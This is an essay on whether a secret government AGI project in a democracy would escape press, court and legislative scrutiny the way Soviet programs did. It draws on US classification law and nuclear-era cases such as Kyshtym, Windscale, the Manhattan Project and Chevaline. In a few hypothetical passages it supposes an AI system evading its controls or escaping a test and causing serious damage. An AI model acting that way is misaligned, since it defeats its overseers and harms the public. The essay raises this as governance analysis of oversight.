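# Would a Nationalized AI Project in a Democracy Behave Like a Closed Regime?

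## The question and the background it needs

Historians often blame the Soviet Union's technological disasters on its closed political system, in which no newspaper, court or parliament could expose a dangerous program and force the state to stop it. On this account, state ownership was not the problem. Democracies also own dangerous technology. The French state, for example, has always owned most or all of the company that runs the country's nuclear power stations. It seems, then, that a democracy could take over advanced AI development and run it reasonably safely, because reporters, judges and legislators would find the errors that outsiders in the Soviet Union never heard about.

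Democracies run some of their most dangerous programs in secret, and secrecy keeps information from the reporters, judges and legislators who would otherwise scrutinize them. If a government classified its AI project, the people in charge might face as little outside scrutiny as the head of a Soviet weapons institute did. How close the resemblance is, and how long it lasts, depends a good deal on how secrecy works, which is less familiar than the politics.

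### What nationalization and AGI mean

In a nationalized AI project, a government directly controls the development of the most capable AI systems. The familiar way to gain that control is outright ownership, in which the state buys or seizes a company and appoints its managers.

A government can also leave the companies in private hands and compel them to work for it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains how the United States might do this under the Defense Production Act, which lets the President make companies accept contracts needed for national defense. The Act also lets the President direct the supply of essential materials, services and facilities. A government that took up most of the available computing hardware this way could in effect stop anyone else from training a leading AI model, without owning any AI companies. Lawyers dispute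 whether a President could do this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

The most drastic version is a single government project that replaces the competing private ones. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the US Army's wartime program to build the first atomic bombs. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" that would also race other countries and seek control over AI development worldwide. They credit it with central safeguards and with keeping the technology in few hands, but rate its risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and both researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to develop the ability to halt AI development and eventually to halt it.

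Such a project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as skilled people at essentially all cognitive work. That includes programming, scientific research, military planning and legal drafting, but not manual work such as plumbing.

The choice among these forms of control affects secrecy less than one might expect. US officials can classify information that the government owns or controls, or that anyone produces for it. That would include information produced by a state-owned company, a compelled contractor or a government laboratory.

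### How classification works

Presidents have set the ordinary US rules for classifying information by executive order since 1940. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official may classify information only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security that the official can identify or describe. Information is Confidential if damage is expected, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave". The information must also fall into one of eight categories, including weapons systems, intelligence activities, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. Much AI research could plausibly fit the scientific and technological category, although the order exempts basic research with no clear link to national security.

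That order still governed the system in August 2025, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The office, a small body within the National Archives, oversees classification across the government. It counted 1,661 delegations of the authority to make the initial decision that information is secret. Everyone else who copies or summarizes secret material must carry its markings over to the new document.

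To read a classified document, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" the contents. Agencies grant the clearance after investigating the person's background, and keep checking afterwards. ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022) reports that 4.2 million people held a clearance in 2019, the last year with a published count, and that 1.3 million of them could see Top Secret material. Better figures may be hard to get. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that 63% of the 305 statistics it checked, all used by intelligence officials to oversee the clearance system, were inaccurate or incomplete.

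Need-to-know rules restrict access to classified information more narrowly than clearances do. A Top Secret clearance at one agency doesn't entitle a physicist to read about a reactor at another, so a cleared expert who could spot a program's mistake may never see it.

The classification rules, set by the Obama administration, forbid officials to classify anything to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. People with authorized access may challenge a classification they think improper, and agencies must protect them from retribution. An outsider can request a declassification review, but has to describe the material well enough for the agency to find it, which is difficult if the program is unknown. Internal inspection is limited. In fiscal year 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office visited five agencies and read nine of the guides that tell staff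 what to classify. It found eight of them deficient, but the faults it listed were missing signatures, missing reasons and the like, not concealed crimes.

Classification is also supposed to end. An official who cannot name an earlier date marks the document for release after ten years, or after as many as 25 if it is sensitive enough, with exceptions for information such as the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. In practice, records tend to stay secret for the longer periods. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, complained in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that two sets of records from the commission on the September 11 attacks were still secret, against the commission's stated wishes. One is a 7,000-word summary of intelligence reporting on al-Qaeda before the attacks. Keeping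 these records secret does not break the 25-year limit, which they are only now approaching.

### Special access programs

A special access program is a classified program with stricter limits than usual on who may know about it. These limits sometimes restrict what legislators learn. Only a few senior officials, such as the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, can create one, unless the President authorizes someone else. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules would not protect it.

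The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, ranks the Pentagon's programs by sensitivity (FAS, 2013). The government admits that "acknowledged" programs exist but keeps the existence of "unacknowledged" ones secret. "Waived" programs are exempt from the normal reports to Congress, and only eight senior members of the defense committees may hear of them.

The U.S. Code's *Title 10* bars the Pentagon from starting a special access program until 30 days after it has notified the defense committees. Details that the Secretary of Defense considers too sensitive for the regular reports go only to each committee's chair and senior minority member. The requirement to send those reports annually lapsed at the end of 2021. Presidents have not fully accepted even advance notice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) quotes a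 2017 statement in which President Trump objected to a similar 30-day rule, arguing that authority over secrets comes from the Constitution, not Congress. The Supreme Court has never directly decided how far Congress may limit that authority.

The arrangement has a poor early record. FAS cites multibillion-dollar failures such as the Navy's abandoned A-12 aircraft, and notes that a House committee concluded in 1991 that the special access system was harming the national security it was meant to support. Such complaints had become rarer by 2013, partly because the Pentagon had standardized its management of the programs. FAS considered it impossible to say whether the programs had also become more successful.

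### The nuclear exception

Nuclear secrets have their own system, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act continued the Manhattan Project's strict controls in peacetime, as FAS recounts, and named the protected information "Restricted Data". The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy.

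Restricted Data differs from ordinary classified information in ways that bear on AI. It is "born classified", in the phrase that FAS reproduces, which means that information that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, without any official's decision. It has no automatic release date. It can also cover work that the government neither paid for nor controls. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy determines whether information that a private person generated outside any government contract counts as Restricted Data.

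Executive Order 13526 covers an AI company's work only once the government owns, commissions or controls that work. Congress would have to pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act to make private AI research secret from the moment it is created.

### What the outside checks ordinarily do

In an open government, the legislature approves spending. It can summon the officials who spend the money to explain what they did, and it can end the program or change the law if their answers are bad. Secret programs also go through the budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the Pentagon requested $89.9 billion for classified programs in fiscal year 2025, or 10.6% of its total request. The true figure may be higher because budget documents do not label every such program. Reviewing these programs is harder than funding them, since members and their staff need both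 time and access. Some of the labels are also misleading. For example, the Air Force Department's request included $45.1 billion in "pass-through" funding, which one body requests and another uses.

People injured by a government program can go to court. A judge can make the government hand over documents, order it to stop, and award compensation, and a criminal court can punish the officials responsible. All this starts with someone who knows they were harmed and has some idea who caused it. In military and security matters, US courts have been reluctant to interfere unless Congress has told them to, a pattern the Congressional Research Service traces through several Supreme Court opinions.

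The press tells voters what officials would prefer to keep quiet, and voters can then remove the government. American reporters can use the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, which presumes that government records are open to anyone who asks. The Act exempts properly classified records, but a judge can examine for herself whether an agency has used the exemption correctly.

These institutions rely on one another for information. A newspaper report leads to a hearing, the hearing puts documents on the record, an injured person uses the documents to sue, and the lawsuit gives the newspaper more to report. Classification withholds the information that starts this cycle, so it can weaken every part of it. The legislature is a partial exception because some of its members receive secret briefings, but they cannot repeat what they hear to the voters.

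### The argument in six steps

Together, these facts support an argument against trusting a democracy's open institutions to keep a government AI project safe. They also support a reply to that argument and a response to the reply.

1. Soviet programs went wrong unchecked because outsiders could not learn of errors or stop them.
2. Classified programs in democracies also escape the press, the courts and the legislature.
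3. A government AI project would be classified.
4. While it stayed secret, therefore, it would behave like a program in a closed regime.
5. The reply is that in a democracy accountability returns: the secret comes out, and the outside checks resume their work.
6. The rejoinder is that the harm from AI may be complete by then.

The standard examples for the Soviet premise are Chernobyl and Biopreparat. Specialists found a dangerous flaw in Chernobyl's type of reactor years before the 1986 explosion, but the plant's operators did not know how serious it was. Biopreparat was a network of institutes that developed biological weapons under civilian cover after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them. Scholars dispute how much of this the closed system explains. Bad design and the operators' conduct contributed to Chernobyl, and countries with a free press have had reactor accidents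 too.

Classified programs in democracies vary in how open they are, which the word "escape" obscures. A program that eight legislators know about is less open than a highway budget but more open than one that nobody outside the executive has heard of. The claim that an AI project would be classified is a forecast. Under Executive Order 13526, officials could classify it but would not have to, and they must not classify information when they have significant doubt about the need.

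Even if both claims hold, secrecy alone does not make the project like a closed regime. A closed regime is one in which no outside check can expose, stop or punish official wrongdoing and the rulers can suppress anyone who tries. A democracy with a secret AI laboratory still has elections and working courts. But the argument requires only that these have no effect inside the laboratory as long as voters and judges know nothing about it.

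The dispute over whether accountability returns in time is about irreversible harm, which later exposure, elections or court judgments cannot undo. Most damage from AI is probably not of this kind. If a secret system wrongly flagged people as security threats, a court could still clear their names and compensate them years later. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of AI systems more powerful than people would be irreversible, and Barnett and Scher add a stable worldwide dictatorship. Neither has happened, and researchers disagree widely about how hard it will be to control such powerful AI systems. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that catastrophe could come during training or internal use, before any product reached the public, leaving outsiders with no early accidents to learn from.

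The written time limits on secrecy provide little reassurance, because AGI could arrive before they expire. In 2025 some experts expected AGI before the end of the decade, but a document classified in 2026 for the default ten years stays secret until 2036. Leaks and official inquiries can reveal the facts sooner.

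## What makes a regime closed, and how a secret program differs

Leaks and inquiries about a program help only if outsiders (the reporters, judges, legislators and ordinary citizens who have no part in it) are free to act on what they learn. Four questions test how free they are.

- Exposure: can outsiders learn that the state has done something wrong?
- Stopping: can they compel it to stop?
- Punishment: can they punish the people responsible?
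- Silencing: can those people silence the outsiders?

In a closed regime, the answer to the first three questions is no and the answer to the fourth is yes. A program fails a test when it gets the same answer as a closed regime. Silencing probably matters most, because a government that can jail its critics can keep the other three answers from changing. A government that only hides its mistakes can be exposed if someone talks. Real cases are usually matters of degree, and two programs in the same country can get different answers.

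People who discuss Soviet disasters tend to conflate the political system, state ownership and secrecy. The Soviet weapons plants combined all three, but each can vary without the others. NASA belongs to the US government and does most of its work in public. Lockheed, a private company in a democracy, built the F-117 stealth aircraft, which the Air Force did not acknowledge until 1988, seven years after its first flight. The Soviet Union built the Moscow metro openly and boasted about it. State ownership alone would therefore not make an AI project unaccountable.

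### Experts in charge of the bomb

Most of the theory about secret programs in democracies concerns nuclear weapons. In a 1953 essay that Arms Control Wonk (2016) excerpts, the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) calls what replaced them guardianship. Guardianship, an idea that goes back to Plato, is rule by a small group who supposedly know better than everyone else what is good for the public.

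Guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to serve the public rather than themselves. Dahl argues that nuclear experts have no special claim to moral understanding. Whether to retaliate after a nuclear attack, or when it would be better to surrender, is largely a moral question, and studying missiles does not make anyone better at answering it. He also doubts their technical judgment. Their errors tend to stay hidden from the public, perhaps until it is too late, but enough had come out to worry him. In 1982 the warning center for North American air defense still had no reliable emergency power supply. The official who looked after the briefcase containing the president's launch codes, from the Johnson to the Carter administrations, recalled that no president could open it himself because only the military aides and their chief had the combination.

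Dahl distinguishes between delegating authority, which voters can take back, and alienating it, which they can undo only by revolution. In passages quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy*, he argues that voters who know too little to set safe terms for delegation have in practice alienated their authority. Their country then keeps the outward forms of democracy but has "a de facto regime of guardianship".

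That standard seems too demanding. Few voters could decide the terms on which experts approve drugs or set interest rates, but the electorate can vote out a government that handles either badly. Dahl concedes that American nuclear officials are subject to political controls formally and, to some extent, in practice, whereas true guardians would be free of them. His argument is still a useful warning about AI because it does not depend on secrecy. If he is right, voters might be unable to direct a government's AI project even if the government published everything about it.

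Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of literature, goes further and argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democratic consent. As van Buuren summarizes her argument in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), a conventional war takes soldiers, factory workers and drivers, who can refuse to enlist or to work, so a government cannot fight for long without some public cooperation. A nuclear war takes a handful of people and a few minutes, so nobody else has a chance to refuse. Scarry calls the result a "thermonuclear monarchy". Secrecy makes this worse, and Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) points out that Americans do not know how often presidents may have opened the nuclear briefcase.

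Scarry's critics think she overstates how alone the monarch is. *Bomb Control*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, faults her for giving little credit to arms control efforts by scientists and statesmen, which began with a 1946 plan for international control of nuclear materials, and for overlooking the long struggle over the weapons in and around the government. According to van Buuren, a good deal of the monarchy follows from choices of strategy rather than from the weapons themselves. The president needs to act alone within minutes only to retaliate before enemy missiles land. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first against a Soviet attack on Europe, which is long enough to consult some legislators. Much of the secrecy is also optional, including the secrecy about costs and past accidents.

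But van Buuren still reaches a conclusion close to Scarry's. A nuclear war could destroy the voters, courts and parliaments that would have held leaders to account for it, and no change of strategy removes that possibility. This part of the argument applies most directly to AI, if AI can do irreversible harm. The point about the number of people needed may also apply. An AI laboratory needs many willing engineers today, but it would need far fewer if its AI systems did most of the work.

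### Approving secrets in advance

Secrecy raises a separate problem about consent. Voters may well want their government to do some things that would fail if everyone knew about them, such as catching spies. But officials cannot ask voters to approve a secret operation without giving it away. The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out this dilemma in a 1999 essay, *Democratic Secrecy*. According to Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010), Thompson compared it to the uncertainty principle in physics.

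Thompson's solution is for the public to debate and approve rules about what kinds of information officials may withhold and for how long, instead of approving each secret. Officials then keep particular secrets under those rules, and the public judges the officials when the secrets come out. The American classification system works roughly this way, although presidents wrote most of its rules. Thompson's solution works only if the public can still judge officials when that time comes.

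Thompson also claimed that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the same democratic values that support openness. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, objects that his essay does not show this. He defends openness because it provides accountability, but he defends secrecy because it is sometimes necessary and because the public can approve the rules, neither of which is the same as accountability. She suspects that he is relying on hypothetical consent, the idea that citizens would agree to the secret if someone could ask them. But the officials keeping the secret are also the ones guessing what the citizens would say.

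Somebody therefore has to check whether officials are following the rules, and the political scientist Rahul Sagar doubts that anyone can do it well. According to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, his dilemma is that you need to see a secret to find out whether it hides an abuse. Letting a few legislators see everything doesn't solve the problem, because voters cannot see whether those legislators are doing their job. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar concludes that unauthorized disclosures are the only credible check on the executive, and that the public has to tolerate them even though they break the law and sometimes serve the leaker's own ends.

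Aftergood (2014), reviewing the book, thinks Sagar gives up on official channels too quickly. Between 1996 and 2012, an appeals panel within the executive branch completely overturned agencies' classification decisions in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41%, a high rate for a body that Sagar would expect to side with the agencies. But someone has to know enough about a document to challenge its classification, so the panel's record is much more reassuring about secrets that outsiders already suspect than about the rest.

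The legal scholar David Pozen bases his theory on the difference between shallow and deep secrets. If the government refuses to release photographs of prisoner abuse that the public knows it has, the photographs are a shallow secret. If nobody outside the government suspects the photographs exist, they are a deep secret.

Pozen measures a secret's depth by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. His example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Suppose the CIA tells a few Justice Department lawyers about the plot. The public still knows nothing, but the secret is shallower because people with different training and a duty to enforce the law can now object to the plot. This suggests that the mix of people who know about a secret AI project could matter as much as the number.

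Pozen thinks Thompson's solution also fails for deep secrets. Voters can agree to let officials withhold certain kinds of facts, but they cannot sensibly agree to policies they will have no way to discover, check or influence, because that would amount to giving up self-government on the matter.

Pozen admits that his measure has a weakness, because how deep a secret looks depends on how broadly one describes it. Everyone might know that the government was building AGI, which would make the project a shallow secret, while nobody outside the project suspected that one of its systems had already escaped from a test. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor, raises a different problem, that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct. Outsiders who know that the government is withholding something have a place to start looking, but they still lack the evidence.

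### Kyshtym and Windscale

Two nuclear accidents, eleven days apart in the autumn of 1957, come close to a controlled comparison. Both happened at state-owned plants that made plutonium for nuclear weapons, and both governments treated the work as highly secret, but their political systems were very different.

On 29 September a tank of liquid nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Ural Mountains after its cooling system failed. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city where the plant's workers lived was not on public maps. Most of the radioactive material fell close to the tank, but the wind carried roughly a tenth of it northeast, over an area where about 270,000 people lived.

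The authorities took a week or more to evacuate the roughly 1,000 people in the nearest villages, and did not tell them why they had to leave. Over the next two years, the authorities moved about 10,000 people in all and destroyed contaminated livestock and crops. A regional newspaper attributed the strange glow people saw in the sky to the northern lights.

Some rumors reached the West, but the first detailed public account came in November 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in London, described the disaster in the magazine *New Scientist*. The chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989, almost 32 years after it happened.

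The CIA had known much earlier. Documents it released in 1977, after a Freedom of Information Act request, show that it had been collecting reports of a nuclear accident in the Urals since around the end of the 1950s. By telling the American public nothing, an agency of a democracy helped keep a closed regime's secret for nearly two decades. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, suspected that the agency did not want to alarm people living near American nuclear plants. The usual wish to protect intelligence sources could also explain the silence.

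At Windscale, on the northwest coast of England, workers found one of the site's two reactors on fire on 10 October and put it out with water the next day. Newspapers were reporting the accident by 12 October, and that day officials began stopping milk deliveries from nearby farms. Radioactive iodine from the fire had settled on the grass, and cows were passing it into their milk, where it was especially dangerous to children. Britain had no agreed limit for iodine in milk, so scientists had to work one out during the emergency. Within days the ban covered about 200 square miles, and in the worst-affected area it lasted until late November. Nobody evacuated the residents, but they knew about the fire and why they could not drink the milk.

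The British government was much less open about the causes. Sir William Penney, who had led the development of the British bomb, finished an official inquiry before the end of October. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, kept Penney's report secret because he was trying to persuade the United States to share its nuclear weapons knowledge again and feared the report would make Britain look incompetent. On 8 November the government published a summary that blamed the fire partly on errors of judgment by the staff. The full report became public in January 1988.

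The democracy took about 30 years to give a full official account of its accident, hardly better than the closed regime's almost 32. The two differed in what people learned in the first week, when the information could still protect them. The size of the accidents does not explain this difference, because far more radioactivity escaped at Mayak, which should have made that accident harder to hide. Geography may explain some of it, since the Urals were remote and closed to foreigners, and a milk ban in England could hardly have stayed secret. But the Soviet government had chosen to close the region, and it could have told the villagers the truth.

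Britain passed the exposure test on the Windscale fire itself but largely failed it on the causes. It also did poorly on stopping and punishment. The government never restarted either reactor, but mostly by its own choice. Parliament created a licensing system for nuclear reactors in 1959 but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale. No official faced prosecution.

The two countries differed greatly in how far they silenced people. British farmers, reporters and members of Parliament could keep asking awkward questions as long as they liked. Soviet officials had confined Medvedev to a psychiatric hospital in 1970 for his earlier writings, and stripped him of his citizenship in 1973 while he was in London. He could publish his account of Kyshtym only because he was already living outside the Soviet Union.

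### A state program in the open

Windscale was secret as well as state-owned, so it cannot show the effect of state ownership alone. The Apollo program is more helpful. NASA was a government agency working on a strategic technology in a race with the Soviet Union, but Congress had required it from the start to share information about its work as widely as practicable.

On 27 January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA announced the deaths that evening and had set up a review board by the next day. A Senate committee held a closed hearing on 7 February and a public one on 27 February. The board delivered its report on 5 April, and NASA published it within days. Both houses of Congress held further hearings in April and May.

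Most of the board's members worked for NASA, so the agency was largely investigating itself. NASA also had not told Congress about an internal review from 1965 that sharply criticized the main contractor. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about the review at the February hearing, NASA's administrator did not seem to know which document he meant. But Mondale could keep asking about it in public, and the review came out that spring. NASA redesigned the capsule and did not fly another crew until October 1968.

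The Soviet space program had a similar accident six years earlier. Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died in March 1961 after a fire in a training chamber filled with oxygen-rich air. The Soviet public did not learn of the accident until 1986. Both programs belonged to the state, so state ownership cannot explain the 25-year delay.

### A secret laboratory in an open country

Suppose a democracy builds an AI laboratory as secret as Mayak. It does not appear on maps, its staff may not say where they work, and the president has told no judge or legislator that it exists. Elsewhere in the country, newspapers publish freely and elections take place on schedule. Then an AI system in the laboratory evades its controls and does serious damage, and the managers decide to cover it up.

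The laboratory fails the exposure test as long as its existence stays secret. It therefore also fails the stopping test, because Congress cannot cut off money for a project it has never heard of and nobody can ask a judge to halt it. Elections still make a difference, because a new president may learn of the laboratory on taking office and close it, owing nothing to the people who built it. Soviet leaders changed too, but voters did not remove them. But an election could just as easily bring in a president who likes the laboratory, and the voters would not know they had made that choice.

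Secrecy also shields the laboratory's managers from punishment, though perhaps only for a time. Criminal law still applies to them, and prosecutors could charge them if the facts came out before the statute of limitations expired. But several other secrets in democracies lasted for decades, longer than many statutes of limitations allow.

A secret AI laboratory in a democracy has less power to silence people than a closed regime does. Its managers can threaten their own staff with dismissal or prison, which may keep the secret for years. They have no such power over an editor who finds out anyway, or a neighbor who notices the laboratory's electricity lines. This is the main difference between the laboratory and the Soviet Union's Mayak plant, but it helps no one until some information gets out.

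*Creaky Leviathan* (Sagar, 2013) suggests that how secure that difference is in the United States depends heavily on politics. Sagar is replying to Pozen's argument that senior officials rarely punish leaks because a permissive system suits them. He thinks officials are often afraid of the reaction. When the Justice Department seized Associated Press phone records after a 2012 story about an al-Qaeda bomb plot, the newspaper industry condemned the seizure as an attack on the Constitution. Yet federal law already makes it a crime to publish certain secrets about communications intelligence. If Sagar is right, reporters depend partly on the government's reluctance to use powers it already has.

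The laboratory would resemble a closed regime in silencing critics if that reluctance disappeared and the courts went along. The government might start prosecuting editors as well as their sources. Congress might make private AI research secret from the moment of its creation, as it did with nuclear weapons information, and officials could then threaten scientists who had worked out the danger for themselves. A president might postpone an election or ignore a court order. The laboratory's AI could make any of this easier by helping officials find and intimidate their critics.

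## What legislatures knew about secret programs and could stop

Legislatures vote on the funding for large laboratories, so it would be unusual for no legislator to have heard of one. Officials who want to keep a program secret have more often told a few senior members and hidden the cost from the others under a dull budget heading. The informed members then vouch for the program to their colleagues. The second step of the argument is that a secret program escapes the legislature's control. Whether it does depends on how much the informed members learn and what they can do about it.

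### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the Second World War, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Congress provided the money, but hardly any members knew what it was for.

At first the Army did not have to ask Congress for separate funding for the Manhattan Project. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, explains that the early money came from a general appropriation for Army engineers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, applied the need-to-know rule to members of Congress just as he did to his own staff.

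Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, came close to finding out about the atomic bomb project. In March 1941 the Senate had given him a seven-member committee and $15,000 to investigate the defense program, and its careful reports soon won other members' respect, according to the US Senate. In 1943 the committee took an interest in a huge construction site near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building reactors to make plutonium. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, telephoned Truman that June and said the site was part of a very important secret development. Truman replied that this was all he needed to know. He asked again in 1944, after more complaints of waste, and Stimson refused. Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

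By early 1944 the project had become too large to keep hidden from all of Congress. It needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and President Roosevelt told his officials to brief the leaders of both parties. On 18 February Stimson, the Army's chief of staff and the government's chief wartime scientist met the Speaker of the House and the two House party leaders. Four senators heard the same briefing in June, bringing the total to seven of Congress's 531 members. The officials told them, among other things, the cost so far, the bomb's likely power and its place in military strategy. But all the information came from people who wanted the money, and the seven had promised secrecy, so they could hardly ask anyone else. They pledged their full support, and the House leaders agreed to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose.

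Other members could see that something was going on. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) described their "growing restlessness and impatience". About 120,000 people worked on the project, and some of them evidently talked to their congressmen. By then a fund Patterson supervised, called "Expediting Production", was covering part of the project's cost. That February he had asked a House subcommittee, in closed session, for permission to move more money into the fund. He told its members that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far but declined to answer several other questions, and they raised no objection.

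Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to satisfy. Officials had already talked him out of visiting the project once. On 24 February 1945 he told Patterson that he had a duty to find out what the War Department was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that this was the department's most secret and most important project, and that he did not know its nature himself. He later advised Stimson to show Engel roughly how much the department had spent on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy the congressman for now. Groves recalled in a 1965 interview that he spent most of an afternoon with Stimson working out how to handle Engel (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *General Leslie Groves's Interview*).

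Engel dropped his objection in return for a promised visit. In May he and four colleagues spent two days at the uranium plants in Tennessee, with Groves as their guide, and came home convinced that the Army had spent the money well.

Secrecy gave Engel some leverage. The War Department could not risk a debate on the House floor, so one stubborn congressman could win a concession that he might never have won over an ordinary Army camp. But the concession was only a tour, and his concern was waste. Very few members knew enough to ask whether the country should build the bomb or what it should do with it.

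### The committee that knew almost everything

After Hiroshima, Congress arranged for some of its members to know much more. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of the program. It also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* reports that scholars rank the Joint Committee among the most powerful committees in the history of Congress.

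Much of that power came from information. The law required the agency to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee insisted on hearing about decisions before officials made them. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Pentagon's nuclear work. The committee could also write legislation, which no other permanent joint committee of modern times could do, and it employed about 20 staff when the standard allowance was ten. From 1951 the agency had to put any plan to share secret atomic data with another country before the committee for 30 days, which gave members time to block it. (The Supreme Court ruled against vetoes of this general kind in 1983.)

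A legislature can therefore be informed about secret programs, but secrecy kept most legislators ignorant of them. Stuart Symington sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the United States had or where it kept them. He found out only after joining the joint committee in 1971. Many members of Congress felt inadequately informed about nuclear weapons, according to a White House file in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library on a bill to give Congress annual reports about them.

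The 18 members who did know mostly wanted the programs expanded. Green and Rosenthal, whose 1961 study the Congressional Research Service relies on, thought the essence of the committee was "its positive sense of mission". It pushed for the hydrogen bomb, saved the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it, and ignored budget ceilings that would have ruled out projects it liked. When the House Appropriations Committee criticized the agency, the joint committee generally defended it. Its members also championed a nuclear-powered bomber, which President Kennedy canceled in 1961 after about 15 years and $1 billion of work had failed to produce one.

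By the 1970s, critics commonly charged that the committee had become the program's advocate. Symington said he was shocked at how close it was to the agency and the Pentagon. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished the committee in August 1977, as worries grew about reactor safety, nuclear waste and the spread of weapons.

Secrecy probably explains only part of this. The agriculture committees tend to favor farm subsidies even though they work mostly in public. The joint committee was also willing to confront the agency. It fought Lewis Strauss, the agency's chairman in the mid-1950s, when he withheld information, and it made his successor promise to cooperate before the Senate confirmed him. But the committee shared the agency's goals, and secrecy kept out many of the skeptics who might have argued with them. The new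 committees that some people propose for AI could likewise share the goals of the project they supervise and hear from few skeptics.

The duty to inform Congress continued after the committee was abolished. The US Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees* (2020) requires the Energy Department to keep the ordinary committees that oversee it "fully and currently informed". Congress set up the House and Senate intelligence committees in the 1970s, after the Church Committee's inquiry into intelligence abuses. They have had the same right to be informed from the start, but have never had as much influence as the abolished committee.

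### Britain's billion-pound secret

Britain's Parliament knew less. The Chevaline program added decoys and tougher warheads to the missiles on Britain's Polaris submarines so that some warheads would get past the defenses around Moscow. *Britain and the Chevaline Project*, a history based on declassified papers, traces the program to the late 1960s and finds that even many Cabinet members in four governments did not know about it. Francis Pym, the Conservative defense secretary, announced it to the House of Commons on 24 January 1980.

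Edward Heath's Conservative government had decided in principle to go ahead with the project. Harold Wilson's Labour government made the main funding decision in 1974, when the estimate was £240 million. Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament, gives the later figure as about £1,000 million. Retail prices more than doubled between 1974 and 1980, so inflation explains much of the increase, but not all. A member of the House of Lords asked when Parliament had first heard of the project, and the minister did not have the date.

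Parliament had been approving the money all along as part of a much larger sum for defense. Even after the announcement, Pym refused to say how much the project had cost each year, because the figures would give clues about its timetable (Hansard 1980). He did say that development was nearly complete and that spending had passed its peak, so canceling Chevaline at that point would have saved little.

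By the 1979 election, well-informed outsiders took it for granted that the government was improving Polaris. In Pozen's terms, the secret had become shallow. But members of Parliament still had no cost figure to challenge and no separate vote on the program.

The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, took up the case in 1981. The next year it complained that the project had run for about a decade without ministers properly telling Parliament that it existed or how fast its cost was rising. The ministry began sending the committee more information about its major projects. A 1983 law also gave the government's chief auditor a right to examine even the most secret defense projects, though not the intelligence agencies' own budget, as a member explained in Hansard (1987).

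Those reforms left a gap because the ministry told the auditor's office about its most highly classified projects but did not tell the committee, an arrangement that a minister described in Hansard (1990). Elected members therefore could not ask whether such a project was worth having, although the auditor could check its accounts. *Secret Society and Zircon*, on the journalist Duncan Campbell's website, recounts his 1987 charge that the government was hiding a £500 million spy satellite from the committee. The auditor and the committee's chairman both denied this, saying the project was still at a preliminary stage.

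The Public Accounts Committee's *New select committee proposed to provide scrutiny of highly confidential spending* (2024) made the same complaint, warning that nuclear weapons and special forces probably had management problems that Parliament could not see. The ministry used to publish a yearly update on its nuclear upgrades, but British Pugwash's *The Compelling Case for Scrutiny of DNE* (2026) found none for 2023 or 2024. Nuclear programs cost £10.9 billion in 2024–25, or 18% of the defense budget, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*.

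### Eight members at a time

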